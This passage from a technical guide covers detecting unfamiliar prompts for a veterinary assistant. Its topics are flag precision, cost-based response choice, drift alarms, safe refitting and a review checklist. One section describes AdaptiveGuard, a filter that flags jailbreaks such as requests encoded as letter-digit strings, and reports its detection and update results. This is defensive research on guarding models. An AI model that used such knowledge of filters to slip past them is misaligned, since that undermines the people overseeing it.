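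When unfamiliar prompts are rare, small changes in the false-flag rate can greatly change the share of flags that are correct. In a simulation with 2% unwanted emails, Bista and colleagues compared two thresholds for a classifier that caught more than 99% of them. Lowering the false-flag rate from about 0.8% to 0.6% reduced false flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised the share of correct flags from 71% to 78%. A weaker score would miss more unfamiliar prompts at such a strict threshold, so the builder should compute both the catch rate and the false-flag rate before tightening it.

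### Choosing a response

A flag shows only that a prompt is unusual. The other checks in the system can suggest what to do about it:

| What the checks show | Response | Veterinary example |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks information | Ask for it | A dose question without the dog's weight |
| The topic is in the collection, but the retrieved passages lack the answer | Retrieve again, then say that the documents don't cover it | How long a drug acts |
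| The topic is outside the collection and harmless | Redirect, or answer without documents if the scope allows | The capital of Australia |
| The topic is close to the scope, and a mistake could do harm | Pass to a person | A dose for a rabbit |
| Only the language, length or format is unusual | Continue with the normal checks and log the prompt | A long discharge letter |
| None of these applies, and nobody is available | Decline | A garbled message at night |

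The first row usually depends on an instruction or a reading check, because a distance score may not change when information is missing, and the probe gate described earlier did worse than a one-line instruction.

When several responses are possible, the builder can compare their expected costs. Let q be the probability that a flag is right, M the cost of answering a prompt that the system should have stopped, R the cost of refusing a familiar one, and H the cost of a person's time. Assuming that the person always handles the prompt correctly and that declining an unfamiliar prompt costs nothing, the costs per flag are:

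- Answering anyway: q × M
- Declining: (1 − q) × R
- Passing to a person: H

With q = 0.23, M = 40, R = 10 and H = 6, the expected loss is 9.2 for answering, 7.7 for declining and 6 for passing the prompt to a person, so the practice should pass flagged prompts to its staff. If a tenth of all prompts were unfamiliar, q would be 0.62 and declining would have the lowest expected loss, at 3.8. At q = 0.23, declining is better than answering only if the loss from wrongly answering a prompt is more than about 3.3 times the loss from wrongly refusing one. Redirecting works like declining with a smaller R, because the owner learns where to look. A clarifying question adds one message and makes sense when the reply is likely to settle the matter.

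The probability q usually rises with distance, so a detector can use several thresholds, each with a different response. Bista and colleagues automatically clear emails with p-values above 0.10. They send those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and they block the rest, though staff can reverse a block. Under exchangeability, at most 0.5% of legitimate emails are blocked. For the assistant, the responses in order of increasing distance might be a reading check, referral to a person, and refusal.

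### When the distances move

A fixed threshold can stop working when users ask about new topics. If the practice starts selling a new flea treatment, questions about it are in scope but far from the reference set. A new template or model version is more disruptive because it shifts every vector, so the builder has to refit the detector from the stored texts.

Wording alone can also set off the detector. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 banking requests without changing what the customers wanted. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of the paraphrases but only 18% of requests from new categories. If the practice added a step that tidies up owners' messages before the assistant reads them, the detector might start flagging nearly every prompt.

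Flags can also become too rare. In *ADAPT*, Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026) studied a router that sends each query to one of several specialist services, or to a general service if no specialist stands out. Its score is the gap between the highest and the median relevance among the specialists. With more specialists, an off-topic query is more likely to match one of them by chance, so the gap grows. A threshold set for 3 specialists and reused for 14 let through 34% to 68% of off-topic queries across the three models compared. Overall accuracy was only 2 to 5 points lower than with a threshold that rose with the number of specialists, because most test queries were on topic. A document collection probably has the same problem, since each added passage can raise a query's top similarity but never lower it.

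### What to log and when to raise an alarm

For each prompt, the system should record:

- the score, the p-value and the response
- the versions of the model, template, reference set and threshold, and the numerical precision
- the prompt's length and language, and the closest reference prompt
- a reviewer's verdict, if there is one

Where privacy rules allow, the builder should keep the text too, so that a new version of the detector can score it again.

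The simplest signal is the share of prompts flagged. In the example, 639 flags per 10,000 prompts are normal, and chance moves this number by about 24. But a builder who checks it every day will eventually see a large deviation even if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues use a running test that allows for repeated checks. The test tracks a value that starts at 1 and changes with each prompt. With a normal flag rate of at most 7% and a worrying rate of 12%, a flagged prompt multiplies the value by 0.12/0.07, or 1.71, and an accepted prompt multiplies it by 0.88/0.93, or 0.946. If the chance of a flag never exceeds 7%, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the builder checks. The normal rate must include flags on the usual unfamiliar prompts, so 5% would be too low here.

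This test reacts slowly to late changes. If the flag rate rises to 12% on the first day, the test's value reaches 20 after about 190 prompts. After 4,000 ordinary prompts, the value is so small that the same rise takes about 4,500 prompts to detect. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) address this in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by dividing the starting value among many copies of a test that begin at different times, so that one begins just after the change. Their test uses the scores instead of flags. When changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, it detected them two to five times faster than earlier tests on simulated and image data.

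Checking only the flagged prompts doesn't show how many unfamiliar prompts the system accepts. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that thresholds set on familiar images alone accepted between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar ones on a standard benchmark. In its method, people label every flagged input and a small random share of accepted ones, and the method gives more weight to each unfamiliar input found among the accepted ones. If the practice labels 5% of its 9,361 accepted prompts, it reads 468 and should find two or three of the 51 misses. Each miss found counts as 20 in the estimate. The estimate is rough, but the sample can also uncover kinds of unfamiliar prompt that the detector never flags.

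A distance score on the prompt can't detect changes that affect only the correct answers. If a dosing guideline changes, for example, owners may still ask the same questions. *WATCH* (2025) describes monitoring that distinguishes such changes from changes in the inputs.

### Refitting without admitting everything

A builder should refit the detector after any change to the model, template, layer or precision, when a topic is added to the scope, and when labelled samples show that the false-flag rate has moved away from its target. After each refit, the builder should follow the order given by Bista and colleagues, which is to freeze the scorer, calibrate it on fresh familiar examples, and then deploy it. A rise in flags alone is not a reason to refit, because the extra flags may be correct.

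Refitting automatically on the traffic that the detector accepted can make it accept more unfamiliar prompts over time. In the example, 51 of the 9,361 accepted prompts are unfamiliar. If many of them concern the same topic, refitting makes that topic look more familiar, so the next version accepts more prompts about it, and these are then included in the following refit. A few additions can be enough, as the 20 Swahili conversations in the test by Feng and colleagues showed. Tests for drift have a related problem. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that if each new observation joins the comparison sample, observations after a change can make later ones look less unusual. Comparing with a fixed reference set reduces the problem.

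Accepted traffic also lacks the familiar prompts that the detector wrongly flagged, which pushes the threshold the other way. Each recalibration on accepted traffic removes another 5% of the remaining familiar prompts. After ten rounds, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, would still pass. A builder may see more false flags overall even as the detector starts accepting one unwanted topic.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured both effects on images, with a target false-flag rate of 1% and a calibration set in which 5% of the images were unfamiliar. Leaving those images in raised the threshold so much that a clean set would have caught almost twice as many unfamiliar test images. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the calibration set lowered the threshold too far and raised the false-flag rate to 3.6%. Labelling the 50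 highest-scoring images and removing only those confirmed as unfamiliar recovered most of the missed detections and kept the false-flag rate at 0.8%.

The practice's safest source of new calibration prompts is a random sample of all its traffic, including flagged prompts. A staff member labels the highest-scoring prompts in the sample and removes only those that are out of scope. Prompts added to the fitting part need closer review, because an unfamiliar prompt there changes the distances themselves. The practice should also keep a fixed set of out-of-scope prompts and check after every refit that the detector still flags them.

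### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines a Mahalanobis score with automatic updates. The filter is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 137 million parameters that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It also flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the distance to the nearer class mean exceeds a threshold. The unfamiliar prompts are jailbreaks, such as requests encoded as strings of letters and digits. The filter's training also used about 17,000 jailbreaks from another collection, not only familiar prompts.

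On a test set of 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 familiar prompts, the distance score flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 96.1%. These figures imply about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of familiar prompts. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should flag only 1% of familiar prompts. Much of the difference is probably because the threshold was set on training prompts instead of held-out ones. The share of correct flags was high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If only 200 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the same rates would produce 191 correct flags and about 339 false ones, so only 36% of flags would be correct.

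After a prompt is flagged, the filter adjusts a small set of added weights. It took a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best blocking rate on a new type of attack, while LlamaGuard, an existing filter, took a median of 4. After these updates, the filter's F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard.

The researchers updated the filter only on jailbreaks it had correctly detected. A live system that treated every flag as an attack would also learn from false flags, which would outnumber the attacks by almost two to one in the 2% example. A person should therefore confirm that flagged prompts are attacks before an update uses them. Each update also creates a new model version, which needs a refit and a new threshold.

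### Review checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags nearly all familiar prompts from the first day | The builder set the threshold on the fitting prompts | Compare average distances on fitting and held-out prompts |
| The system flags all long prompts | The reference set contains only short ones | Plot scores against length; add long familiar prompts and refit |
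| The system flags one language or format | The reference set has almost no examples of it | Translate or reformat familiar prompts and score them again |
| Flags jump after a model update | The reference vectors come from the old model, template or precision | Send stored prompts through the live system and compare vectors; refit and recalibrate |
| Flags jump without a model update | A new topic, or a new step that rewrites prompts | Read a sample of flags and group them by closest reference prompt |
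| Flags become rare while off-topic answers increase | Unfamiliar prompts in the reference set, or a larger document collection | Score the fixed out-of-scope set with the current and previous versions |
| False flags rise after every refit | The builder recalibrates on accepted traffic only | Recalibrate on a random sample of all traffic |
| AUROC is high, but reviewers reject most flags | Unfamiliar prompts are rare | Recompute the share of correct flags at the live rate |
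| Dose questions without a weight pass | The score measures familiarity, not missing information | Test the instruction or reading check on minimal pairs |
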